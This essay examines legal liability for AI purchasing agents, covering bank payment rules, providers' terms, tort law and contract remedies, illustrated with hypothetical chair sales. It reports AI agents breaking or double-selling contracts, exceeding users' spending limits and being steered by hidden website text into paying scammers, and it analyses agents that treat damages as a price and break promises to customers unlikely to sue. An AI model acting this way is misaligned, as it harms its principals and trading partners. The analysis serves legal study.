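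This is encouraging, but people carried out the deals, so it is not evidence that AI agents keep their promises. The agents had no chance to keep a payment or sell a bicycle twice after agreeing on a price. The employees were volunteers who knew each other, had agreed in advance to honour the results and were mostly spending the company's money. Strangers with $40,000 at stake would have more reason to argue. Anthropic says the set-up does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

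If the snowboard's new owner had refused to pay, he would probably have lost for the same reason as the seller in the $34 deal, since the other side could not have known about the mistake.

The project also revealed a kind of loss that contract law doesn't remedy. Anthropic ran three more markets in parallel, in which nobody exchanged goods. In two of them, it randomly gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. When both models sold the same item, Opus got $3.64 more on average, a large difference when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. With Haiku, the bicycle's seller would have received $27 less without any breach or mistake by the buyer, and might never have known.

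In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, agents traded books for employees at six offices. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Better models alone would not fix that. A principal who already owns a snowboard and doesn't want another has to tell the agent so or approve the purchase.

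## Reversed payments and claims against the agent's provider

A principal whose agent buys an unwanted snowboard normally has to pay for it, but the bank or card issuer may reverse the payment, or the agent's provider may be liable for the loss.

### When a payment counts as unauthorised

In the United States, the federal rule Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days generally loses no more than $50, as Colliander (2026) explains in *Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. The limit is higher for later reports. The Truth in Lending Act sets a $50 limit for credit cards, and the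 big card networks have voluntarily promised that cardholders will pay nothing.

Consumers who give an agent their login details will find it hard to use this protection. Under Regulation E, a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave account access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary applies this exception even to a relative or colleague who takes more than the consumer allowed. If the exception covers software, a user who gives an agent a bank password and a $100 limit bears the whole loss when it spends $150.

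According to Colliander, no regulator or court has yet decided whether it does. A user could argue that nobody gave a "person" access, because software is not a person. But the result would be much the same, because if the agent is only a tool, the user made the transfer, just as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's user as the one who visited Amazon.

The user has a better claim if a thief steals the password from the agent and empties the account, since the user never gave the thief access. The claim is harder if hidden text on a website tricks the agent into paying a scammer. Consumers who are themselves tricked into sending money usually have no claim under Regulation E, and the agent's payment looks more like theirs than like a withdrawal made with a stolen password.

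The condition about benefit causes a further problem. The shopper whose bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 did at least receive the eggs.

Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may find themselves paying for agents' mistakes. That seems unlikely where the bank sent exactly the sum the agent requested, because the bank made no error.

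### When a card payment can be reversed

Payment law is more useful against a seller that breaks its promise. A consumer can dispute a credit card charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right, although the card networks' own rules often let them dispute such a charge. PYMNTS's conference report *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that shoppers' grounds for disputing an agent's purchase differ between credit and debit cards.

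The buyer of the resold chairs is a company, so its ability to reverse a payment would mostly depend on the card network's rules. If it paid its $5,000 deposit by card, it could ask the card issuer to reverse the payment once the delivery date had passed. A reversal would return the deposit but none of the $15,000 the buyer lost on the chairs. It would not settle the legal dispute, so a seller that thought it had performed could still sue for the price.

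A company that pays by bank transfer has less protection. Under the part of the Uniform Commercial Code that covers such transfers, a bank can generally treat an order as the customer's own if the order passed a commercially reasonable security check that the bank and customer had agreed on. An order from an agent that holds the company's credentials will pass the check. The company also cannot dispute a completed transfer with its bank merely because the chairs never arrived.

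None of these rules deals with a purchase that the user authorised and the seller delivered, but that the user never wanted. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The airline and the hotel supplied what the agent ordered, so the user has little basis for a complaint to the card issuer.

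### Banks' terms for outside agents

In October and November 2026, several large American banks changed their terms to make customers responsible for the AI agents they use. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24. They treat an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" and cover both business customers and consumers, according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). *AI Banking Liability* (The Korea Daily, 2026) reports that the customer is liable even if the agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection statute provides otherwise.

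Wells Fargo also expects customers to withdraw an agent's authority in good time, keep proof and show it to the bank on request. The customer remains liable until the bank has been told. A spokesperson said that customers can give and withdraw authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot always see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop and it carried on anyway. For consumer accounts, the answer under Regulation E seems to be that the agent's transfers are unauthorised once the customer has told the bank, and federal law makes the bank prove otherwise. Business customers cannot rely on that rule.

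The online broker Robinhood puts "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent" on the user but offers spending limits and an off switch, according to *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026). The retailer Target treats an agent's choices as the customer's own.

| Company | Position on customers' outside agents | Who bears the loss under its terms |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Treats their instructions as the customer's | The customer, even if the agent exceeds its authority |
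| JPMorgan Chase | Forbids them to log in with the customer's credentials | A customer who lets one in anyway |
| Citi | Does not let them log in or make transactions | The customer, even if the agent leaks the credentials or is hacked |
| Robinhood | Accepts their orders | The user |

Citi's position on hacking is the most doubtful of these. Federal law does not let consumers waive their rights under Regulation E, which was written to cover thefts like those made with a leaked password. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan acknowledge that their disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

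Besides the risk of mistakes, the banks have a commercial reason to discourage outside agents, which could move customers' idle cash to wherever it earns the most interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, according to an estimate that Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Citi's new terms also exempt its own AI agents. These terms are therefore not a neutral judgement about who can best prevent errors.

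By contrast, American Express extends its safeguards to purchases made by AI agents through a scheme called Agent Purchase Protection, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. The company also requires agents to stay within spending limits and other boundaries that the cardholder has set, which should make the protection cheaper to offer.

Terms like these are a good guide to what a bank will argue, but not to who ends up paying. A bank may refund a long-standing customer even when its terms allow it to refuse, and a customer who reads that everything is at their own risk may never ask for a refund. Finding out who pays would require figures on how many customers disputed an agent's payment, how often the agent had exceeded its instructions, and who bore the loss, but no bank appears to have published them. In May 2026 the U.S. Payments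 Forum, a trade group of banks, card networks and merchants, still regarded responsibility for failed agent purchases as unsettled, according to Digital Transactions (2026).

### What providers accept responsibility for

Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, another bank that changed its terms in November, thinks AI developers should pay for accidents involving customers' money. A New York enforcement attorney at the conference that PYMNTS covered also wanted providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Providers accept far less liability than this in their own terms.

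In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay merchants. Its terms leave delivery and returns to the merchants and preserve the user's existing rights to dispute card payments, according to Wagman. For now the user must approve every purchase, which prevents many mistakes but makes it hard to claim later that a payment was unauthorised.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their services to individuals "as is" under their general terms, without a warranty of accuracy. OpenAI limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the past 12 months. Anthropic used the same formula but counted only the past six months. Business customers of both companies could generally claim up to 12 months' fees.

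Suppose the furniture seller pays $200 a month for its agent, on terms like those for businesses. The $34 deal cost it $4,000 measured against its $38 floor, or as much as $21,000 if it could have sold the chairs at the market price. It could recover at most $2,400 from the provider, and would first have to show that ignoring the floor breached a contract that promised very little.

In the resold deal, the seller may have nothing to claim, because it is still $5,000 ahead after paying the first buyer damages.

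One reasonable argument for making providers pay more is that the law should put a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, a theory Gabison and Xian (2025) discuss in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. Users may be unable to detect a defect in an agent, or to fix one they detect. But providers cannot predict what their customers will use an agent for, and may not want to accept a risk they cannot measure. Gabison and Xian conclude that providers and users should divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have made clear what each would owe without a contract.

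The ContractSim experiment gives some support to both sides. Telling agents not to break contracts is easy and greatly reduced breaches, but a principal has few easy ways to prevent the rest. A fair contract might therefore make the provider liable only when the customer gave clear instructions and the agent ignored them. A $2,400 cap would give the provider little reason to prevent a $21,000 loss.

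### Why tort law rarely helps

The buyer of the resold chairs would have to sue the seller's provider in tort. In its legal statement of July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce mainly concluded that existing English law can deal with harm from AI, usually through contract and otherwise through negligence. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Companies that build a general-purpose model are less exposed to liability than careless users or developers of an application with a narrow purpose. A firm that sells a specialised purchasing agent would therefore be more exposed than the laboratory whose model it uses.

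However, English courts do not normally award damages in negligence for financial loss alone. The classic example is *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), in which contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The steelworks recovered £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 profit it would have made on four further melts it could not start while the power was off. Judges worry that a single careless act could otherwise make someone liable to an unlimited number of businesses, and think that companies can protect themselves by contract. The chair buyer's $15,000 is like the profit on those four melts, because none of the buyer's property was damaged.

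Courts make exceptions, for example when the defendant has taken on responsibility for advice or information that the claimant relies on. Such a claim is easier to bring against the company a chatbot speaks for than against the software's supplier. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the taskforce would look for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment, not in the false answer itself. The firm also reports the taskforce's view that someone who merely passes on text as AI-generated, without knowing whether it is true, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

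Claimants with a valid negligence claim may still lose part of their damages. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI system's route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists. A principal who lets an agent keep trading after several obvious mistakes would be in a similar position. The taskforce's statement does not bind judges, though Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive.

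Strict product liability helps the chair buyer even less. In Britain it covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, so it would rarely apply to AI outside physical products such as household appliances. In the United States, as Gabison and Xian explain, someone harmed by a defective product can claim against any company in the supply chain, whereas someone harmed by a service normally has to prove carelessness. They think AI agents have features of both. Whether an agent counts as a product or a service makes little difference to the chair buyer, because American product liability law also generally excludes purely financial loss.

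The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive removes the doubt about classification by treating software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes are not covered, and the recitals expressly exclude purely financial loss. If an agent that controls a home heating system lets the pipes freeze and burst, its provider may have to pay for the ruined floor, but the user could not recover the overpayment under the directive if the agent bought heating oil at twice the market price.

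Where the directive does apply, a company cannot exclude or limit its liability by contract, so a $100 cap would not protect it. The distinction between physical and financial harm therefore matters a great deal. Someone who suffers minor physical harm from an agent's mistake may be fully compensated, while a small business that loses its savings gets only a subscription refund.

### California's bar on the autonomy defence

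California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, but a disappointed customer still needs a ground for suing.

The chair buyer already has a contract claim against the seller. A claim against the provider is harder because the buyer has suffered only financial loss, and AB 316 does not remove that obstacle. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused negligence damages to businesses that had lost income when a gas leak drove residents out of the area. A chair buyer suing a provider would face the same objection.

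The statute is also closer to the British position than it first seems, because it keeps the defence that the harm was unforeseeable. The provider may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have expected the agent to sell the same chairs twice. The 2026 experiments on broken promises would make that argument hard to win.

### Allocating unexpected outcomes in advance

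Two businesses that use agents can agree beforehand on who bears which mistakes. The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are preparing standard terms for this purpose. The Institute has not yet approved the draft of May 28, 2026, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*. Companies that trade regularly could put the terms in a framework agreement, and a marketplace could include them in its conditions for users.

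Each business starts by accepting the legal effects of what its own system does. The parties can then make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", which the draft defines in three alternative ways. The choice would decide the unwanted chair sales:

| An outcome is unexpected if it | $4 deal | $34 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Falls outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract | Binding, unless the contract sets a price range or similar limit | Binding, unless the contract sets such a limit |
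| Was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Not binding | Probably binding |
| Deviates from the parameters that the user set in accordance with the contract | Not binding, if the seller had set a minimum price | Perhaps not binding, because the seller had set a $38 floor |

The last row is the most surprising because, if the contract lets the parties set their own price limits, the seller could escape the $34 sale even though the buyer had no way of knowing about the floor. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law would not allow that. A buyer that accepts this definition takes a risk it cannot see, and should ask for a better price or a different definition.

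The draft also offers four versions of the consequences of an unexpected action. In one, the action does not bind the party whose system took it. In another, that party can only ask the other side to agree to set the action aside, which is of little use when the other side has bought chairs for $4. A third requires prompt notice but also lets the party adopt the deal. Combined with a definition based on private settings, this would give the seller much the same free option over the $34 sale as ratification can under agency law, until the time for prompt notice runs out. The fourth seems the fairest, because a party that does not object promptly stays bound.

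Businesses can also list the systems they will use. If a business then switches to another system, the draft can treat the switch as a breach, or require the business to compensate the other side for any losses and give up the exception for unexpected outcomes. That would discourage a seller from suddenly replacing a tested agent with a cheaper one.

These terms would not help the seller in the resold deal, because the exception covers what a system does in making or performing a contract between the two parties, and the second sale was to somebody else. They also do not make the provider pay, because the provider is not a party to them.

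### Recording what the agent agreed to

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitrations, has an open standard called the Legal Context Protocol. It records the terms a merchant offered and those the agent accepted, and it pauses high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). The record would help the chair buyer prove that the seller's agent had promised 1,000 chairs at $40, but it cannot by itself settle who should bear the cost of a broken promise.

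Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what the user asked for and approved in mandates, which are cryptographically signed and tamper-evident. In the $34 deal, a mandate could prove that the seller had set a floor of $38, and the log of accepted terms could prove that the agent had gone below it. Together they would give the seller good evidence against the agent's provider, but they would not release the seller from the sale, because the buyer still could not have seen the limit.

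The result would change if the buyer's agent could check the mandate before accepting. The buyer would then know about the floor and could not reasonably rely on a price of $34. Wagman wants merchants' agents and payment companies to be able to verify such limits without seeing the user's private instructions. This is hard when the limit is a price, because a buyer's agent that could test one figure after another would soon discover the floor and offer exactly $38, when the seller might have got $45. A marketplace could avoid this by checking the price only once, after both agents had agreed on it, and cancelling the sale if it was too low.

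## Choosing between damages, rescission and specific performance

A marketplace that checks every price can stop some unwanted sales, but if a sale goes through under a valid contract and the chairs do not arrive, a court has to choose a remedy. The calculations below again assume 1,000 chairs and a market price of $55 on the delivery date. They also assume that the buyer learns on that date that no chairs are coming, because New York's sales statute uses the market price when the buyer learned of the breach.

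### What the seller would owe

In the resold deal, the buyer agreed to pay $40,000 for the chairs and has paid a $5,000 deposit. Replacement chairs cost $55,000. The buyer still has the other $35,000, so it needs $20,000 from the seller, which is its deposit plus $15,000 in expectation damages. The seller resold the chairs for $60,000, $20,000 more than the buyer had agreed to pay. After returning the deposit and paying the damages, the seller is still $5,000 better off than if it had delivered.

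| Remedy | Resold deal ($40) | $34 deal | $4 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for not delivering | $15,000, plus the $5,000 deposit | $21,000 | $51,000 if the contract stands |
| Rescission for mistake | No, because the seller wanted this price | No, because the buyer could not have known about the $38 floor | Yes, if the buyer knew or had reason to know of the error |
| Order to deliver | Unlikely, because the buyer can buy similar chairs | Unlikely, for the same reason | Very unlikely, because the price was a mistake |

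The seller in the $34 deal should deliver, because refusing gains it nothing and adds the cost of a lawsuit. If it refuses, it owes $21,000 in damages but still has the chairs. If it then sells them for $55,000 and pays the damages, it keeps $34,000, the same as if it had delivered. The seller could easily misjudge its position by directly comparing the $21,000 with the $4,000 it falls short of its floor price by delivering.

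Damages are the natural remedy when a seller breaks a contract to supply mass-produced chairs, because the buyer can use the money to buy the same chairs elsewhere. The main objection is that the award often leaves out losses the buyer suffered.

### Losses that damages leave out

Suppose the buyer is furnishing a conference centre and loses a $30,000 fee because the chairs do not arrive. The seller owes that money only if it had reason to know of the risk when the agents made the deal. The rule goes back to *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to copy it. The mill stood idle, but the court refused to award its lost profits because a carrier would not normally expect a mill to have no spare shaft.

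With AI agents, the warning may reach only software, as when the buyer's agent mentions the conference centre in a message that nobody at the seller's company reads. A court would probably still find that the seller had reason to know, because the seller chose to receive messages this way, and a company cannot avoid notice by leaving its post unopened. An agent could also easily attach a list of every conceivable loss to every order, and a judge could reasonably treat such a list as no warning at all. Even when a loss was foreseeable, the Restatement lets courts limit damages if full recovery would be disproportionate.

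The buyer must also take reasonable steps to limit its loss. If it waits a month without acting and chairs then cost $70, it can still claim only $15 a chair. When an agent can find and order replacements within a minute, a court may consider only a shorter delay reasonable, at least for standard goods, though the buyer's managers would still need time to approve a $55,000 purchase.

This duty gives a seller a reason to admit early that it will not deliver. Suppose the seller in the $34 deal tells the buyer two weeks before the delivery date, when similar chairs cost $45. The buyer can wait a commercially reasonable time to see whether the seller changes its mind, but should then buy elsewhere. If it could have bought them at $45, its damages would be $11,000 instead of $21,000.

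Legal fees are often the largest loss that damages leave uncovered. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a buyer that spends $8,000 to recover $15,000 keeps $7,000. Rescission and specific performance have the same problem when they require a lawsuit. The parties can reduce it by agreeing that the loser will pay the winner's costs, or by using a quicker procedure such as arbitration.

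### Efficient breach

Some lawyers and economists see nothing wrong with the seller's $5,000 profit from the resale. Under the theory of efficient breach, people should be free to break a contract when they gain enough to compensate the other side in full and still profit. The buyer receives $15,000, buys similar chairs and is no worse off. The new customer gets chairs it was willing to buy at $60 each. If the law had forced the seller to deliver, the chairs would have gone to a buyer that could have managed with others.

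Whether the breach created any value depends on why the new customer paid $60 when similar chairs cost $55. If it needed chairs the next morning and no other seller could deliver in time, the breach moved them to someone who valued them more. But if the customer had not checked other sellers' prices, the $5,000 is only a transfer from the customer to the seller.

Critics also doubt that buyers receive full compensation. If the buyer's legal bill is $8,000, the breach leaves the two companies $3,000 worse off in total, before counting the seller's own costs.

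Others reject the theory on principle. In their view, the buyer contracted for chairs and did not give the seller an option to pay $15,000 instead. If the seller had delivered, the buyer could have resold the chairs to the new customer and made the extra $5,000. Defenders reply that the buyer wanted chairs to sit on and has no obvious claim to a customer the seller found. Calculations can't easily settle this disagreement, because it is partly about whether keeping a promise matters when breaking it harms nobody.

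A more practical objection is that the seller could have offered the buyer $17,500 to give up the chairs, leaving each of them $2,500 better off than if the seller had delivered. The seller would keep $2,500 less than it would after breaching and paying damages, but it would avoid the cost of a lawsuit. The usual reply is that such negotiations take time and the buyer may hold out for more. That reply is weaker for AI agents, because two agents that agreed on a sale by exchanging a few messages can agree to cancel it the same way. If the buyer's agent insists on the whole $20,000, the seller can deliver the chairs at the agreed price. Telling an agent to ask for a release before selling to someone else would therefore keep most of the benefits of efficient breach without the lawsuit.

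### When breach pays but creates nothing

The theory also assumes that the buyer always collects its damages. Many buyers do not sue, and some who sue cannot prove their case or get the seller to pay. A seller that cares only about money will break a contract when

G > p × D

where G is its gain from the breach, D is the damages it would owe, and p is the chance that it will have to pay them.

Suppose the seller's agent resells the chairs at the market price of $55. The seller gains $15,000 and owes the buyer $15,000 in damages. If the chance of having to pay is one half, the seller comes out $7,500 ahead on average, and the buyer loses the same amount. The breach creates no value, because the new customer could have bought similar chairs elsewhere at the same price, so any legal costs are a net loss.

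| Chance of paying damages | Expected profit from reselling at $55 | Expected profit from reselling at $60 | Damages needed to remove the profit at $55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 75% | $3,750 | $8,750 | $20,000 |
| 50% | $7,500 | $12,500 | $30,000 |
| 25% | $11,250 | $16,250 | $60,000 |

These figures leave out the deposit and the harm to the seller's reputation. If the seller returns the deposit only when it loses a lawsuit, both the gain and the damages rise by $5,000, and the expected profit at 50% and $55 becomes $10,000. The harm to the seller's reputation may matter more than the damages if the company depends on repeat customers.

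American courts do not normally award punitive damages for breach of contract alone, so a buyer with a $15,000 loss will not receive $30,000 to make up for other buyers who failed to sue. In theory, a larger award could offset the low chance that a breaching party has to pay.

Courts could instead take away the seller's gain. This is called disgorgement, the remedy advocated in the *Michigan Law Review* article. In the $60 resale, the seller would then owe $20,000 instead of $15,000. That removes the profit if every buyer sues. If only half do, the seller still expects to make $10,000, compared with $12,500 under ordinary damages, so disgorgement alone is a weak deterrent.

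Under the American Law Institute's 2011 summary of the law of restitution, an injured party can claim the profits of a deliberate breach, but only if damages would not adequately protect that party. A buyer that can replace its chairs therefore could not claim the seller's profits, but the rule would suit a buyer whose antique set the seller had sold to someone else. It is unclear whether a breach is deliberate if an AI agent committed it and no person chose it. However, the seller has certainly chosen to breach if it discovers both sales while the set is still in its warehouse and then ships the set to the higher bidder.

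Making payment more likely is usually better than increasing the damages, because it helps the buyer who suffered the loss and does not overcharge a seller who made an honest mistake. Sajja and Zimmermann point out that repeat dealing, reputation, arbitration and penalties can each make it rational to keep a contract, although none of these operated in their simulation.

### Machines that treat damages as a price

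An AI agent might apply this condition more consistently than a person would. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) examines this possibility, mainly for accidents involving machines such as self-driving cars. It explains that a legal rule such as a red light can be understood as a prohibition, with a fine for people who ignore it, or as a price, so that driving through it means accepting a small chance of a modest fine and a somewhat higher chance of a crash.

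In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares only about the material consequences of breaking the law. Most people are not like this, and stop at a red light even on an empty road. Lemley and Casey argue that engineers who write a rule into a machine must either program a flat prohibition or give the forbidden act a penalty that the machine weighs against its other goals. Flat prohibitions work badly when exceptions matter, for instance when a car must run a red light to escape an oncoming truck. Lemley and Casey therefore expect most machines to weigh penalties, and so to behave like Holmes's bad man.

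Economists have long suggested raising penalties when wrongdoers are unlikely to be caught, as in the last column of the table above. This seems unfair when applied to people, because a few unlucky offenders receive very harsh punishments. Lemley and Casey think it would be less troubling for robots, which can include both the size and the probability of a penalty in their calculations. But this argument does not carry over well to contracts, because the principal pays the damages, and a small furniture company that owed four times its customer's loss would be as unlucky as any other offender.

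An agent that calculates well could also make the problem worse by estimating each customer's chance of suing, then keeping its promises to large companies with legal departments and breaking them to small ones. A thousand customers could each lose $20, a total of $20,000, without any of them having a good reason to go to court.

Lemley and Casey also stress that a legal penalty influences a machine only if somebody includes it in the machine's goals. Departments of a company may have different incentives, so the people who set those goals may not be the people who pay the damages. Suppose the seller's sales department tells its agent to maximise revenue, and the agent resells the chairs at $50. Revenue rises by $10,000, but the seller owes $15,000 in damages and loses $5,000. The agent would resell the chairs even if the buyer were certain to sue, because its goal doesn't include damages.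 The seller has good reason to fix this but may not notice the problem until the claims arrive.

The 2019 article's description of machines has aged less well. Lemley and Casey wrote that machines lack common sense and strictly follow their instructions. Today's AI agents can follow an instruction such as "avoid breaking contracts" without a programmer listing every exception or putting a price on each breach. In ContractSim, such instructions greatly reduced breaches but did not eliminate them. A principal can give its agent something like the ordinary attitude that people should keep their promises, but it has to want to do so, and Lemley and Casey's point about incentives therefore still holds.

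The main recommendation is that the law should focus less on whether a machine was at fault and more on making somebody pay for the harm it causes. Contract damages at common law already work this way. They fail to deter breach mainly when buyers do not collect them.

### Damages agreed in advance

The parties can make damages easier to collect by stating in the contract the sum owed for a breach, known as liquidated damages. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual harm, the difficulty of proving the loss, and the difficulty of obtaining another adequate remedy. A term that sets an unreasonably large sum is void as a penalty. English courts are somewhat more lenient, and ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in performance.

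In the chair sale, a clause setting damages at $15 a chair would probably be valid, and the buyer would not need evidence of the market price. A clause setting them at $100 a chair, or at $100,000 on a $40,000 order, would almost certainly fail in an American court. So would a clause modeled on the rule in Wyse and colleagues' game, where a player who could not supply a promised chip lost its entire score.

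The penalty test also limits how far the clause can raise damages to make up for a low chance of payment. If the buyer has a 50% chance of being paid, the seller would have to owe $30 a chair before a resale at $55 stopped being profitable. A judge would compare that figure with the buyer's likely loss of $15 and might refuse to enforce the clause. Having a marketplace hold a deposit from the seller, as a clearing house does, would be safer because the damages stay the same and the buyer is almost sure to receive them.

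A fixed sum may turn out to be wrong. If chairs rise to $80, the buyer loses $40 a chair and receives only $15. The clause can instead use a formula, such as the average price of recent sales on the marketplace minus the contract price. This works for goods that people sell often, but not for an antique set.

### Undoing a mistaken sale

Rescission suits the $4 deal. It removes the buyer's claim to $51,000 in damages if the buyer knew of the error or, in American law, had reason to know of it. American courts can also release a seller from a mistaken deal that would be unconscionable to enforce, even if the buyer suspected nothing, unless the seller had accepted the risk of the mistake.

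Rescission can protect a careless seller from the consequences of its own software, and a seller that expects courts to undo bad deals may test its agent less thoroughly. But the buyer in the $4 deal loses only a windfall that it had no reason to count on. A court could also require the seller, as a condition of undoing the sale, to reimburse what the buyer spent because of the deal, such as $600 paid for a truck before the seller noticed the error.

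It is harder to defend how much rescission can depend on a single fact. Suppose the seller's agent had offered the chairs at $20. A buyer might reasonably have thought this was a clearance price, or might have suspected an error and kept quiet. The seller owes $35,000 in the first case and nothing in the second, so both sides have a strong incentive to spend money arguing about what the buyer knew. Exchanges avoid most of this argument by cancelling trades based on price, and two furniture companies could put a similar rule in their contract.

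In the resold deal, the buyer might also want to end the contract because the price of chairs had fallen. If it were $30 a chair by the delivery date, the buyer would have no expectation damages to claim. But it could cancel, recover its $5,000 and buy chairs elsewhere for $30,000, which is $10,000 less than it had agreed to pay.

### Orders to deliver

Specific performance makes most sense when money cannot buy a substitute. The Uniform Commercial Code allows it for unique goods and "in other proper circumstances", and a buyer's inability to find replacements is strong evidence of the latter. Under the Restatement, a court deciding whether damages are adequate considers how hard it would be to prove the loss or buy a suitable substitute, and how likely the buyer is to collect the money.

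The buyer of 1,000 ordinary chairs would normally fail this test. It might do better if the seller had little money, but courts are wary of letting one customer get ahead of the seller's other creditors. If the buyer had instead agreed to pay $40,000 for an antique set that was still in the seller's warehouse, the buyer would have a strong case, because the set's value is uncertain until it sells and it can't be replaced.

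A judge may refuse to order specific performance even when money is inadequate. The Restatement's grounds for refusal include a mistake that led to the contract, a grossly inadequate price, and unreasonable hardship to the party in breach or to others. Even if a buyer's $4 contract remained in force, the buyer would therefore probably receive damages at most. Hardship was also why B2C2 did not get its Bitcoin from Quoine.

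If the seller's agent has resold the antique set to someone who knew nothing of the earlier sale and has taken it home, a court will normally let that person keep it. An AI agent can complete a second sale in seconds, whereas even an urgent court order takes hours or days. A buyer who badly wants a particular item can reduce this risk by asking the seller to mark it as sold in its stock system, or by collecting it immediately.

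Opponents of specific performance worry that it gives the buyer too much bargaining power. Suppose another customer offers $60,000 for the antique set, and the buyer would be just as happy with $10,000 as with the set. If a court orders delivery, the buyer can demand almost $20,000 to release the seller. This is a good reason not to order delivery of ordinary chairs, because a court can calculate the buyer's loss fairly accurately. For the antique set, the court has no reliable way to find out that $10,000 would satisfy the buyer, so damages might be much too low. Bargaining over the order at least makes the seller pay a price that the buyer accepts.

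### Ordering the agent or its principal

Lemley and Casey explain why a court would achieve little by ordering the seller's AI agent to perform, even though the agent handles the sales. A machine is unlikely to be a party to the case and does not carry out court judgments by itself, so an order to a robot "really means ordering someone else" to change how it behaves.

A court order to change an AI agent's behavior would usually be directed at its owner, who may have neither the technical skill nor the legal right to alter the software. The developer may also struggle to comply, because it is hard to remove something a system has learned. American courts must state what a company has to do, rather than just order it to obey the law. For a self-driving car, Lemley and Casey suggest an order to stop whenever the chance that a pedestrian is about to enter the intersection exceeds 0.2%. They would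 give companies time to test the new code, since a hasty change could cause worse accidents.

These difficulties are much smaller for a sale of chairs. "Deliver the set to the buyer by Friday and sell it to nobody else" is a clear order, and the seller can obey it without changing the AI model, for instance by removing the set from its online catalogue or by switching off the agent and having an employee load the truck. If the agent sells the set anyway, the court can hold the seller in contempt. American courts do not generally require proof of intent to disobey for civil contempt, so the seller could not simply blame the software.

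Lemley and Casey also discuss shutting a dangerous system down, which they call the "robot death penalty". They would use it rarely, because it also ends whatever the system does well. An order against a provider could also change or disable software that belongs to thousands of customers who had no chance to be heard. A broken sale of furniture is very unlikely to justify such an order.

Michalski (2018) argues in the *Utah Law Review* that courts need a new form of jurisdiction over robots themselves. Otherwise, he warns, people whom robots injure will face unnecessary costs and insurmountable procedural hurdles. His proposal would be most useful when nobody can identify the principal, for example if an agent trades from an anonymous cryptocurrency account. But the court would still need a person or company, such as the exchange that holds the agent's money, to carry out its order.

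### Contracts that perform themselves

A court has a different problem when software has already performed the contract wrongly. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, examined this in advice to the government in November 2021. Its main conclusion, given on its *Smart contracts* page, is that existing law can deal with smart legal contracts without new legislation. These are binding contracts in which a computer program defines some or all of the obligations or performs them automatically. The programs usually follow simple conditions of the form "if X happens, do Y", according to the opening paragraphs reproduced in barnoldlaw's *UK Smart Contracts* (2022).

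Suppose the buyer of the chairs pays its $5,000 deposit into a program. The program pays the seller if the carrier's system records the delivery of 1,000 chairs by June 1, and otherwise returns the money. In the resold deal, the buyer would get its deposit back without asking anyone and would have to sue only for the $15,000.

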